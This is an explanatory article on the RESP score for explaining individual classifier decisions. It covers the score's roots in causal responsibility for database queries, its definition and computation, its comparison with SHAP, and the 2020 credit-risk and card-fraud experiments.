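# The RESP score: explaining a classifier's decisions by causal responsibility

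## Before 2020: causes, responsibility and scores for features

RESP is a score for explaining individual decisions of a machine-learning model. In the standard example, a bank's model refuses a customer's loan application and the customer asks why. RESP scores each item in the application (age, income, recent credit inquiries) by how far changing it would change the decision, and the bank can then name the item with the highest score. Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed RESP in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* at DEEM, a workshop on data management for machine learning held alongside the SIGMOD database conference in June 2020.

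The RESP score came out of database research. Leopoldo Bertossi, an emeritus professor of computer science at Carleton University, had studied for years which database records cause a query to return its answer. In *Unifying Causality, Diagnosis, Repairs and View-Updates in Databases* (2014), Bertossi and Salimi connected that question to older work on repairing inconsistent databases and diagnosing faults. Dan Suciu of the University of Washington, another of the RESP paper's five authors, had helped define causes for query answers in 2010.

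### Classifiers, entities and labels

A classifier is a program that takes a list of feature values and returns a label. The list describes a single case, which Bertossi and colleagues call an entity; here it is a loan applicant. The label is 1 if the loan is refused (the bad outcome) and 0 if it is granted. The program may be a decision tree, a neural network or anything else. A black-box explanation needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, while a white-box explanation also uses its internal weights or structure.

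A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for a developer or an auditor. A local explanation concerns one decision about one entity, which is what the refused customer wants. RESP gives local, black-box explanations by ranking features, so the bank's answer can be as short as "too many credit inquiries in the last seven days". Banks often turn down people with many recent inquiries to stop them opening accounts at several banks in quick succession. Other methods return a whole altered application instead. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, for example, search for the application closest to the applicant's that receives the other label.

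Bertossi and colleagues acknowledged that there was no agreed benchmark for telling a good explanation from a bad one. Much of the case for any particular score therefore rests on the principle behind it, which for RESP is causality.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The oldest test for a cause is counterfactual, meaning that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, trace the test to David Hume and show a case where it fails. Two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn the forest down. The forest would still have burned without the first match, and likewise without the second, so by this test neither arsonist caused the fire.

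Halpern and Pearl fix this by running the test under a contingency, a hypothetical situation in which something else has already changed. If the second arsonist had dropped no match, the fire would depend on the first match, so the first match is an "actual cause". The second match is also an actual cause by the same reasoning.

Without limits, this move lets in too much. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Had Suzy not thrown, the bottle would have depended on Billy, so a careless choice of contingency makes Billy's throw a cause as well. Halpern and Pearl therefore describe each situation by structural equations, which state how the value of one variable follows from the values of others. They then impose three conditions:

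- The supposed cause and the effect both really happened.
- Some change to the cause, together with some contingency, makes the effect disappear. The contingency without that change must leave the effect in place, even if any of the variables on the path from cause to effect go back to their original values.
- The cause has no idle parts. "Lighting a match and sneezing" fails, because lighting the match is enough.

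Both throws count as causes unless the model includes an equation under which Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's has not, in which case Billy's throw is not a cause. Halpern and Pearl defend this dependence on the model by arguing that people who disagree about causes are often disagreeing about which model fits the facts.

Actual causation is all or nothing. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed before the effect depends on the cause in question. Something that is not a cause has responsibility 0. In their election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. At 1001–0, it falls to 1/501.

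These numbers lie between 0 and 1, but *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they do not behave like probabilities. For example, the eleven voters' responsibilities add up to 11/6. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives open to the person acting, so responsibility in this sense is not a moral notion either.

### Rows of a database as causes

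Halpern and Pearl define causes over a whole network of equations, including the intermediate steps. *Why so? or Why no?* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2009) adapts this definition to databases by letting only the inputs be causes, because someone querying a database cares about what the query means, not the steps by which the system evaluates it.

A year later Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, gave the short definitions that RESP later took over. The candidates for causes are tuples, that is, rows of the database. A tuple is a counterfactual cause of an answer if deleting it makes the answer disappear. It is an actual cause if there is a set of other tuples, the contingency set, whose deletion leaves the answer standing but makes it depend on the tuple in question. Its responsibility is

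$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \text{size of the smallest contingency set}}$$

and 0 if it is no cause at all. The user can also declare some tuples fixed, so that they count neither as causes nor as part of a contingency set.

Their worked example uses a film database. A user thinking of Tim Burton asks for the genres of all films by directors called Burton and is surprised to find "Musical" on the list. The film *Sweeney Todd* has responsibility 1/3 because two other directors, David and Humphrey Burton, must be removed from the database before the "Musical" answer depends on that film. The three directors' own rows also score 1/3. *Manon Lescaut*, one of three musicals by Humphrey Burton, scores only 1/5 because its smallest contingency set contains his other two films and the other two directors. The top of the ranking is the useful part because it shows the user the one musical that Tim Burton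 made and that the query also matched two other directors called Burton.

Responsibility can also give equal scores to causes that contribute unequally. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2020) gives the example of a database that stores the links of a small network, with a query that asks whether any path leads from point *a* to point *b*. There are three separate paths, of one, two and three links. Every link has responsibility 1/3, since it takes one deletion to cut each of the other two paths, however long they are. The direct link gets no higher score than the others, even though it connects *a* to *b* by itself and they do so only in combination. Babak Salimi, Bertossi and colleagues had proposed an alternative in 2016, the causal-effect score. It keeps each of the other links with probability 1/2 and compares the chance of a path with the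 link present and with it absent. The direct link then gets about 0.66, the links of the two-step path 0.22 each and those of the three-step path 0.09 each. Counting the smallest contingency set loses information that an expected value keeps, and RESP also uses an expected value, which it combines with the count.

### From rows to an applicant's features

A classifier, like a query, takes inputs and returns one answer. Bertossi and colleagues therefore replaced deleting a tuple with changing a feature's value. Because a feature can take many values, while a tuple is only present or absent, a counterfactual cause becomes a pair made up of a feature and a new value that flips the label from 1 to 0 when nothing else changes.

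Their example is Alice, who is 30 and has been refused a loan. Setting her recent credit inquiries to zero would not get her the loan at 30, but it would if she were 35. The pair "inquiries, zero" is therefore an actual cause with a contingency set of size 1, her age, provided that changing her age to 35 would not flip the label on its own. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Alice's age is also an actual cause, by the same two changes in the other order, and it also scores 1/2 unless some other age would flip the label on its own.

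"Cause" has a narrower meaning here than in the forest fire example. The definition has no equations linking one feature to another, so changing Alice's age to 35 does not lengthen her credit history or raise her income. The score identifies a cause of the classifier's label, not of Alice's financial position. This limitation is reasonable for a black-box explanation, because the explainer sees no intermediate steps that a contingency could change.

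A high score also does not mean that a person can easily change the feature. In a 2022 talk, *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond*, Bertossi described an 18-year-old plumber whose loan the classifier would grant if he were 25, so age has responsibility 1. Income has responsibility 1/2, because a rise from 70,000 to 80,000 would get him the loan only if he also moved from Harlem to Brooklyn. Bertossi remarked that the plumber can act on the top-scoring explanation only by waiting seven years, while he may be able to find a new job and move to a new neighbourhood.

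### SHAP, the score from game theory

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which by 2020 was the popular way to score features. Its most widely recognised implementation is the Python library shap, according to *midr* (2025), a paper on another method of interpreting black-box models.

SHAP builds on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its players. Each player's share is the amount by which the earnings rise when that player joins the group, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

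In SHAP the features are the players, and a feature joins when its value is revealed. Before any of Alice's features are known, the best guess at her label is the average label over the population of applicants. Once her age is revealed, the guess becomes the average over applicants of that age. Once her inquiries are revealed too, it becomes the average over applicants who match her on both. When every feature is known, the guess is her actual label. Each feature's contribution is the change in the guess when that feature is revealed. This change depends on which features were already known, so SHAP averages it over all orders in which the features can be revealed.

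Write $v(S)$ for the expected label of a random entity that shares the applicant's values on the set of features $S$. With $n$ features, the score of feature $F_i$ for entity $e$ is

$$\text{SHAP}(e,F_i)=\sum_{S \not\ni F_i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{F_i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $F_i$. In any one order the steps lead from the average label to the applicant's own label, so their sum is the difference between the two. The averages over all orders have the same sum:

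$$\sum_i \text{SHAP}(e,F_i)=L(e)-\mathbf{E}[L]$$

A toy version of Alice's case shows how SHAP and responsibility differ. Suppose the bank grants loans only to applicants who are at least 35 and have no recent inquiries, and that half the population passes each test, independently of the other. The bank then refuses three quarters of applicants, so the average label is 3/4. Whichever of Alice's two features comes first raises the expected label from 3/4 to 1, and the second adds nothing. The two features share this increase of 1/4 equally, so each has a SHAP score of 1/8, while each has a responsibility of 1/2.

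If the bank instead refuses only those who fail both tests, either change alone would get Alice her loan, so both responsibilities rise to 1. The average label is 1/4, and the SHAP scores are 3/8 each. Both methods give each feature a higher score under this second rule, but SHAP divides a fixed total that depends on how common refusals are, while responsibility counts only changes to Alice's application.

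The sum property is a large part of SHAP's appeal. Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley value has this property and also meets two other requirements: a feature missing from the input gets no credit, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. Bertossi and colleagues offered no comparable theorem for RESP in 2020.

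### Why the authors wanted something else

Bertossi and colleagues had meant to evaluate SHAP rather than invent a score, but they ran into the amount of computation it requires. The formula uses an expected label for every subset of the features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee had themselves called exact computation challenging and offered approximations. Bertossi and colleagues proved that exact SHAP scores are intractable even under a very simple model of the population, in which every feature varies independently. This mattered particularly to database researchers, who thought a bank would have to produce local explanations while the customer waited, often after comparing that customer with all the others.

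Their other reason was the principle that a good explanation should rest on causality, an idea they often found in the literature but without an agreed definition. They argued that SHAP has no causal meaning and pointed out that its scores can be negative, as some were in their own experiments. The negative scores are a weak criticism, because a negative score means that learning the feature's value lowered the expected label. The value therefore counted in the applicant's favour, which a customer may well want to know.

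The contrast between causality and game theory is also less sharp than the 2020 paper makes it. Bertossi wrote in his survey of the same year that the Shapley value has a counterfactual element, since it compares outcomes with and without a player. He also reported that the causal-effect score for database rows, which he had helped design as a causal measure, coincides with the Banzhaf index. That index is closely related to the Shapley value but averages over sets of players instead of orderings.

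## How RESP is defined and computed

Bertossi and colleagues built RESP on a simpler score called COUNTER, the expected change in the label when one feature takes a random value and all the others stay fixed. RESP equals COUNTER whenever COUNTER is not zero. When it is zero, computing RESP requires a search for other features to change first.

### COUNTER and RESP

In the definition of RESP, $e^*$ is the entity, $L$ is the classifier and $F_i$ is the feature. The definition also uses a probability distribution over entities, which represents the population of applicants.

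$$\text{COUNTER}(e^*,F_i)=L(e^*)-\mathbf{E}\big[L(e)\;\big|\;e\text{ agrees with }e^*\text{ on all features except }F_i\big]$$

Suppose Alice's label is 1 and a randomly drawn age would get her the loan 30% of the time. The expected label is then 0.7, and the COUNTER score of age is 0.3. For a refused applicant, COUNTER is the probability that redrawing the feature flips the label.

Bertossi and colleagues use a loan example to show why the distribution matters. Alice has been refused a loan. A clerk looks through millions of earlier customers and finds one from Luxembourg who got the loan and matches Alice in everything except place of origin. Place of origin is therefore a counterfactual cause with responsibility 1. But it is a poor explanation, and COUNTER gives it a score close to 0, because the vast majority of people who otherwise match Alice were refused too.

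Sometimes no single change flips the label, and COUNTER is then 0 for every feature. For these cases RESP uses a contingency set $\Gamma$, whose features take new values $w$. Let $e'$ be the entity after those changes, which must leave the label alone, so $L(e')=L(e^*)$. The score for this contingency is

$$\text{RESP}(e^*,F_i,\Gamma,w)=\frac{L(e')-\mathbf{E}\big[L(e'')\;\big|\;e''\text{ agrees with }e'\text{ on all features except }F_i\big]}{1+|\Gamma|}$$

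The numerator is COUNTER for the altered entity, and the denominator is the penalty from the responsibility formula. As a procedure:

1. Compute COUNTER for the feature. If it is not zero, it is the RESP score.
2. If it is zero, change one other feature, in every way that leaves the label alone. After each change, compute COUNTER for the original feature and divide by 2.
3. If every result is zero, change two other features and divide by 3, and so on. Stop at the first size that gives a non-zero result, and keep the largest result of that size.

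The last instruction settles a case that the 2020 paper left open, where several contingency sets tie for the smallest size. The paper's definition maximises over the new values $w$ for "the smallest set", which implies that there is only one. But changing Alice's income and changing her address might each make her age matter, with scores of 0.4 and 0.1. The formula in *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2023) takes the maximum over all contingency sets of the smallest size, so age would score 0.4.

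Bertossi (2020) points out in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* that the score lies between 0 and 1 when the label to explain is 1. The paper also discusses entities with label 0, but the formula fails for them. The numerator becomes 0 minus a probability, so no score is positive, and taking the maximum selects the contingency with the weakest effect. The easy fix is to swap the labels before explaining a granted loan.

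### A worked example

Lackner's diploma thesis at TU Wien, *Score-based Explanations of Classification Outcomes and Answers to Database Queries* (2023), works through a classifier with two features, A and B. The features are independent, and each takes the values 0 to 3 with equal probability. The table gives the label for each combination.

| | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
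| A = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The entity to explain is (0, 0), which has label 1. Redrawing B means moving along the top row, where one value in four gives label 0. The COUNTER and RESP scores of B are therefore both 1/4.

Redrawing A means moving down the first column, where every label is 1, so its COUNTER score is 0 and a contingency is needed. Setting B to 1 is not allowed because it flips the label by itself. Setting B to 2 gives another column of 1s. Setting B to 3 keeps the label at 1, and three of the four values of A then give label 0, so the RESP score of A is (3/4)/2 = 3/8.

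A thus ranks above B, although only B can flip the label alone. Without the expected value, responsibility is 1 for B and 1/2 for A, which reverses the order. Lackner prefers the RESP ranking because changing B alone flips the label only if B becomes exactly 1, whereas almost any change to A flips it once B is changed to 3.

SHAP ranks A and B differently again. The average label over the whole table is 3/4. Learning that A is 0 doesn't change the expected label, whether or not B is already known to be 0, so A has a SHAP score of 0. Learning that B is 0 raises the expected label from 3/4 to 1, whether or not A is already known to be 0, so B has a score of 1/4.

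Because RESP stops at the first non-zero result, a feature's score can fall when its contributions grow. The Shapley value guarantees that this never happens. For example, suppose the classifier changes so that (1, 0) also gets label 0. Changing A alone can now flip the label, but A's RESP score falls from 3/8 to 1/4 because the search stops at the empty contingency. Its SHAP score rises from 0 to 5/32.

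A second weakness is that the distribution applies only to the feature being scored, not to the contingencies. Bertossi justifies the expected value with two cases that responsibility handles badly. In the first, a feature has 100 equally likely values and only one flips the label. Responsibility is 1, while RESP is a more sensible 1/100. In the second, the entity is $(0, a_1)$, the first feature is binary, the second has 100 values, and label 0 occurs only at $(1, a_{100})$. Responsibility gives the first feature 1/2, even though 98 of the 99 possible changes to the second feature don't allow the first to flip the label.

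Averaging does not fix this case, because RESP selects $a_{100}$ as the contingency. With equally likely values, the first feature scores 1/4 whether the second has a hundred values or a million. Likewise, if a lower debt would get Alice the loan only if she were from Luxembourg, debt can score well with "Luxembourg" as its contingency, however few applicants come from there.

### The link to SHAP

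Bertossi and colleagues found one exact connection between the two families of scores. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over all sets of features that might already be known. Group those sets by size, from 0 to $n-1$, and call the part of the score that comes from each size a level. The last level contains a single set, made up of all the other features. Its weight in the SHAP formula is $(n-1)!\,0!/n! = 1/n$, and the contribution it measures is the actual label minus the expected label when only $F_i$ is unknown. That difference is COUNTER, so

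$$\text{SHAP}(e^*,F_i,\,n-1)=\frac{1}{n}\,\text{COUNTER}(e^*,F_i)$$

In the worked example, B has a COUNTER score of 1/4, so the last level contributes 1/8 to its SHAP score and the other level contributes the remaining 1/8. With 30 features there are 29 other levels, and COUNTER uses none of them. RESP differs from SHAP even more, since it equals COUNTER only when the contingency is empty. Bertossi and colleagues read the result as a sign of how different the scores are.

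Lackner illustrates the difference with a fire that needs oxygen, heat and fuel, each present or absent with equal probability. Label 1 means no fire, and the entity has oxygen and fuel but no heat. Heat has a RESP score of 1/2 and a SHAP score of 7/24, of which 4/24 comes from the last level. Oxygen and fuel each have a SHAP score of −1/12, because their presence makes a fire more likely, but a RESP score of 0. Changing them cannot flip the label while heat is absent, and adding heat flips it on its own, so heat cannot serve as their contingency. RESP therefore does not distinguish a feature that counts against the label from one that the classifier ignores.

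### Two models of the population

A bank has only a sample of past applicants, and Bertossi and colleagues considered it impossible to estimate all the necessary conditional expectations properly from a sample. They studied two simple substitutes.

The product distribution draws each feature independently, using its observed frequencies. It covers every combination of values, including those that no past applicant had, but loses all correlations between features. The empirical distribution gives each combination its observed frequency in the dataset, which keeps the correlations but gives every unseen combination a probability of zero.

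RESP does not work with the empirical distribution. To redraw Alice's age while holding everything else fixed, the dataset must contain people who match her on everything else. With a contingency of size $c$, it must contain a row that differs from her in at most $c+1$ features. Suppose the dataset has $N$ rows and feature $j$ has $|D_j|$ possible values. Bertossi and colleagues proved that, for an entity drawn at random from all combinations, the probability that any feature has a non-zero score with a contingency of size $c$ or less is at most

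$$\frac{N\,\big(1+\sum_j|D_j|\big)^{c+1}}{\prod_j|D_j|}$$

The numerator is an upper limit on the number of combinations within $c+1$ changes of some row, and the denominator is the number of all combinations. The paper's example has 30 features with ten values each and 10,000 rows, which makes the bound roughly $300^{c+1}\cdot10^{-26}$. For contingencies of up to eight features, the paper gives $2\cdot10^{-5}$, but its formula yields about $2\cdot10^{-4}$. The error does not affect the conclusion, since an explanation that needs more than eight other changes is of little use.

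The theorem somewhat exaggerates the problem, because real applicants are not random combinations of values and resemble earlier applicants more than the bound assumes. But a near-match can also mislead. If the customer from Luxembourg is the only row that matches Alice on all other features, the expected label given those features is 0 under the empirical distribution. Place of origin then gets a COUNTER score of 1, the highest possible, although it is the explanation that was meant to be ruled out.

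They therefore used the product distribution for RESP and the empirical distribution for SHAP, which is intractable to compute exactly under the product distribution, so their comparison of the two scores is also a comparison of two models of the population. They named better probability models as a main need for future work.

### What each score costs to compute

Under the product distribution, computing COUNTER for a feature takes one pass over its possible values, with one classifier call for each. Thirty features with ten values each take 300 calls. In practice, COUNTER is reportedly non-zero in most cases, so the search often ends there. For a given contingency set, the search can be run as a single SQL query.

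The number of classifier calls grows quickly when the search has to move on to larger contingencies. In the same setting, contingencies of size 1 take about 2,600 calls for one feature, those of size 2 about 330,000 and those of size 3 about 27 million. Limiting the size keeps the computation manageable, but leaves some entities without an explanation.

Computing SHAP exactly under the product distribution is #P-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a large class of counting problems, such as counting the solutions of a logical formula. This holds even for a simple white-box classifier, a monotone 2CNF formula, which joins conditions of the form "$x$ or $y$" with "and" and contains no negations. Setting every variable to 1 always satisfies such a formula, but counting all its solutions is #P-complete.

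The proof turns SHAP's sum property into a counting method:

1. Take any monotone 2CNF formula with $n$ variables as the classifier, so that its solutions are the entities with label 1.
2. Make a dataset of two rows, one all 0s and one all 1s. Each feature is then 1 with probability 1/2, and the product distribution makes all $2^n$ entities equally likely.
3. Compute the SHAP scores of the all-1s entity, whose label is 1. They add up to its label minus the average label, which is 1 minus the number of solutions divided by $2^n$.
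4. Solve for the number of solutions.

For example, five of the eight possible combinations of values satisfy "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)", so the three scores must add up to 3/8. Anyone who can compute the scores can therefore work out the number of solutions.

SHAP still takes exponential time in the worst case under the empirical distribution, but a shortcut helps in practice. As more features become known, fewer rows match the entity, and once all the matching rows have the same label, learning more features changes nothing. This shortcut made it possible to compute exact scores for up to 30 features.

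Comparing COUNTER's single pass with SHAP's #P-hardness makes RESP look easier to compute than it is, because the full search for contingencies is also intractable. Bertossi proved that for some classifiers that are fast to run, deciding whether a feature's responsibility exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete. The proof converts a database into an entity. Each row becomes a binary feature with value 1, and the classifier returns 1 as long as the remaining rows make a fixed query true. A feature's responsibility is then the responsibility of its row, which Bertossi and Salimi had already shown to be hard to compute for some queries.

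This hardness also applies to RESP. A binary feature has only one other value, so its RESP score is its responsibility multiplied by the probability of that value. Dividing the score by that probability gives the responsibility, so a fast way to compute RESP would also be a fast way to compute responsibility. Bertossi's article also credits the 2020 paper with a #P-hardness result for the probabilistic responsibility score, but the proof in that paper covers only SHAP.

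Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, including Bertossi, soon showed that SHAP can be computed in polynomial time for some white-box classifiers. Their 2020 paper, *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, gave an algorithm for classifiers with binary features under product distributions. The classifier must be a deterministic and decomposable circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Deterministic means that no two inputs of an "or" gate can be 1 at once, and decomposable means that the inputs of an "and" gate never share a feature.

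The algorithm reduces SHAP to counting, for each number $k$, the entities with label 1 that agree with the given entity on exactly $k$ features. The two properties make this counting easy. The counts at an "or" gate can be added because no entity is counted twice, and those at an "and" gate can be combined by multiplication because its inputs involve separate features. If either property is missing, the problem is #P-hard again. The formula with five solutions lacks both, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ can both be 1 and $x_2$ appears in both conditions.

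Binary decision trees convert easily into such circuits. Random forests and binary neural networks can also be converted, though Arenas and colleagues warn that the conversion can take a lot of computation. At about the same time, Van den Broeck, Lykov, Schleich and Suciu showed more generally that, under product distributions, SHAP is exactly as hard to compute as the classifier's average label. Three of RESP's five authors contributed to these results, which weakened the computational case against SHAP. For RESP, Bertossi's *Declarative Approaches* left open which classifiers allow polynomial-time computation.

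### What "causal" means here

The 2020 paper justified RESP on causal grounds, but Bertossi later wrote in *Declarative Approaches* that the paper had introduced the score "definitely not on a causal basis". *Declarative Approaches* first derives responsibility for features from interventions and contingency sets, then adds the expected value.

In both versions, the interventions change the classifier's inputs, so RESP still identifies causes of the label, not of Alice's financial position. Anyone can check such a cause by rerunning the classifier with the new value.

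For some purposes, examining a classifier's inputs is the right approach. In one of Bertossi's examples, a moving company's classifier rejects Mary, but changing only "F" to "M" in her record gets her the job. This is direct evidence that the classifier uses gender, even though nobody can make that change in real life.

Changing feature values can produce a record that could not exist, such as the married six-year-old in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (Bertossi, 2023). The product distribution gives such a record a positive probability whenever both values occur somewhere in the data. The classifier may not have been trained on anything similar, so its label for the record may be arbitrary, but the label still enters the score. The empirical distribution excludes these records, but it also makes RESP unusable for most entities.

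*Declarative Approaches* proposes two ways to add knowledge about the world. One is to forbid certain interventions. In an example about playing tennis, the label for a sunny day with normal humidity and weak wind flips if the humidity becomes high, or if the weather changes to rain with strong wind. In a region where rain never comes with strong wind, a rule against that combination leaves humidity as the only explanation. The other way is to give impossible combinations, such as a person under 20 with an overdraft above $50,000, a probability of zero and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Bertossi recommended comparing the two experimentally but did not do so in the article. Both require someone to write the rules, and rules that exclude impossible records do not capture weaker correlations, such as the tendency of older applicants to have longer credit histories.

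## The 2020 experiments on credit risk and card fraud

Bertossi and colleagues tested RESP and SHAP on two public finance datasets. Other researchers had already built a white-box explanation for the first, on credit risk, so the two scores could be compared with it. The second, on card fraud, has no such explanation and served mainly to test how the scores behave when continuous values have to be grouped into ranges. In both experiments, RESP used the product distribution and SHAP used the empirical one, because neither score was workable with the other's distribution.

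### The credit data and the white-box explanation

The credit data come from a 2018 contest for explainable models of default risk, which the American credit-scoring company Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) ran. They cover 10,459 homeowners who applied for a line of credit secured on their home, with 23 features each from credit bureau records. Label 1 means high risk, defined as being likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. It does not mean that the loan was refused. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, note that the applicants came from a population pre-screened as at risk and about half of them would default.

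The white-box explanation belongs to a contest entry that Chen, Lin and colleagues describe in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). Their model sorts the 23 features into ten groups called subscales, each with one to four related features. For each subscale, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) estimates the risk of default from those features alone. Another logistic regression combines the ten estimates into an overall risk. FICO's experts gave the entry the contest's Recognition Award. In the 2021 evaluation, the model was right about 74% of the time, slightly more often than any of the neural networks and tree ensembles tested with it.

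Bertossi and colleagues wanted to use this exact model but could not, because the 2018 paper left out details and the online demonstration did not seem to follow it. They rebuilt the model as best they could. After dropping 588 applicants with no data, they set aside 1,975 for testing. The rebuilt model gave label 1 to 1,020 of these, and all the credit results concern that group. Both the original and rebuilt models rank a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter about 81% of the time, so the rebuilt model predicts equally well even if its weights differ.

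The white-box explanation works as follows:

1. Score each feature by the weight that the model gives to the range containing the applicant's value.
2. Score each subscale by its estimated risk multiplied by its weight in the second regression.
3. Take the two subscales with the highest scores, and from each the two features with the highest scores, or the only feature if there is just one.
4. List the features of the top subscale first, then those of the other.

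The result is a list of at most four features, all from two subscales.

### One applicant in detail

The paper's worked example is an applicant with an overall risk of 0.61, above the threshold of 0.5. The white-box list for this applicant has three features.

| Feature | Value | Feature score | Subscale | Subscale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of credit accounts never delinquent | 89 | 0.57 | Delinquency | 1.74 |
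| Worst delinquency in the last 12 months (coded) | 4 | 1.00 | Delinquency | 1.74 |
| External risk estimate (higher is safer) | 61 | 2.99 | External risk estimate | 1.29 |

The external risk estimate comes last, although it has the highest feature score and, according to Bertossi and colleagues, is the only one of the three that can flip the label by itself. Raising it from 61 to 81 moves the applicant from a range with weight 2.99 to one with weight 0. Based on the published figures, this lowers the subscale's risk from 0.83 to 0.19, its score from 1.29 to 0.30, and the overall risk from 0.61 to about 0.37.

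Bertossi and colleagues give two reasons for the low ranking. The first is that the list is sorted by subscale and then by feature, which they admit would be easy to change. The deeper reason is that the white-box explanation uses only the applicant's current range and ignores the weights of the other ranges. They write that all ranges of the two delinquency features have weights between 1.5 and 1.9, so changing either value makes little difference.

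Those weights do not match the paper's table, where the two features score 0.57 and 1.00. This affects the example because a feature with a score of 0.57 could not flip the label even if its weight fell to 0, since the overall risk would still be about 0.53. For the worst delinquency, however, any range with a weight below about 0.23 would flip it. The paper also lists the two delinquency features in the reverse of the order its rule produces, so the table above has 0.57 before 1.00.

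The deeper reason also applies less well to the original model than to the rebuilt one. Bertossi and colleagues used separate ranges so that each feature would appear only once in an explanation. With separate ranges, a single weight means little, because adding 1 to all of a feature's weights and subtracting 1 from the regression's constant raises that feature's score by 1 without changing any prediction. Chen and colleagues had used overlapping ranges for features like these, such as "below 64" and "below 71", so each weight measures how much the risk score drops when a value crosses one threshold. If a feature's total effect varies only between 1.5 and 1.9, its thresholds together account for at most 0.4. The original feature scores therefore contain some of the comparison with other values that Bertossi and colleagues found missing, although the ranking by subscale would still put Delinquency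 first.

The external risk estimate probably also tells a customer little. Chen and colleagues describe it as a consolidated version of other risk markers, so a customer told that it is too low would mostly still need to know why. RESP considers raising the estimate by 20 points while the record of late payments stays the same, a change that an applicant could hardly make.

### How far the explanations agreed

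Bertossi and colleagues compared the top four features under each method, ignoring their order. The Jaccard coefficient is the number of features that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. For two lists of four, it is 0.14 if they share one feature, 0.33 if they share two and 0.6 if they share three. The last row of the table, added here for comparison, is for two sets of four features drawn at random from the 23.

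| Comparison | Applicants with at least one shared feature | Average Jaccard coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| RESP and white box | 86.8% | 0.276 |
| SHAP and white box | 88.5% | 0.213 |
| RESP and SHAP | – | 0.263 |
| Two random sets | 56% | 0.11 |

All three pairs agree clearly more than expected by chance. On average, RESP overlaps more with the white box than SHAP does, and with 1,020 applicants the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling. But SHAP shares at least one feature with the white box slightly more often, because RESP produced no explanation for 101 applicants. Bertossi and colleagues had limited contingency sets to one feature to save time.

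If those 101 applicants count as having no overlap, as the paper implies, RESP shares a feature with the white box for about 96% of the applicants it does explain, and their average Jaccard coefficient is about 0.31. But no change to one or two features can flip the label for the other 101, so RESP would give no explanation to one in ten high-risk applicants, while SHAP and the white box give one to everybody.

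On average, the RESP and white-box lists share fewer than two features out of four, and RESP is almost as close to SHAP as it is to the white box. These results do not support the claim in the 2020 paper's introduction that RESP is "very close" to the white-box explanation. The results section more accurately reports a "reasonable correlation" and only limited overlap among all three methods. It also notes that the white-box features have to come from two subscales, which limits how many of them a more varied list can match.

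Low agreement is common among explanation methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey (2026), summarising its results in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which explanation is correct usually makes little sense, because each method defines importance through its own assumptions.

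### Which features came first

The better evidence that RESP resembles the white box is the feature each ranks first. Under both, this is most often the number of months since the last credit inquiry, excluding the past week, and several other features also often rank first. But these are totals over all applicants, so the two methods could rank a feature first equally often but for different people. They also differ on the external risk estimate, which is the second most frequent top feature under RESP but never ranks first under the white box.

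RESP's first choices are also spread over more features than those of the other two methods. The white-box method's four most common first choices all come from the three subscales with the largest weights. Bertossi and colleagues consider diversity an advantage, provided all the features are relevant to the outcome, because customers should get individual explanations.

The claim that RESP is more diverse holds for these data, but diversity is weak evidence of quality. Picking a feature at random for each applicant would be even more diverse. If a few features drive most of a model's decisions, those features should appear repeatedly in good explanations. In the card fraud experiment, Bertossi and colleagues themselves treat an even spread of SHAP's first choices as a sign that SHAP has stopped working.

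### SHAP and KernelSHAP

The other two methods rank the months since the last inquiry first more often than any other feature, but SHAP never does. Bertossi and colleagues traced SHAP's result to the empirical distribution. Each value of this feature occurs about equally often with good and bad labels, so learning it first hardly changes the expected label. Learning it late usually changes nothing, because by then the applicant's row is the only match left and the label is already known.

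They add that SHAP gives most of its weight to the cases where very few or nearly all features are known. This is true of each individual set of features but not of the levels, because there are far more sets of middling size. With $n$ features, the total weight of level $\ell$ is

$$\binom{n-1}{\ell}\cdot\frac{\ell!\,(n-\ell-1)!}{n!}=\frac{1}{n}$$

which is the same for every level. The early levels dominate here only because the empirical distribution leaves the later ones with nothing to contribute. That strengthens the paper's main point, that SHAP's low score for this feature is an artefact of the distribution. Bertossi and colleagues expected it to disappear under a better model of the population.

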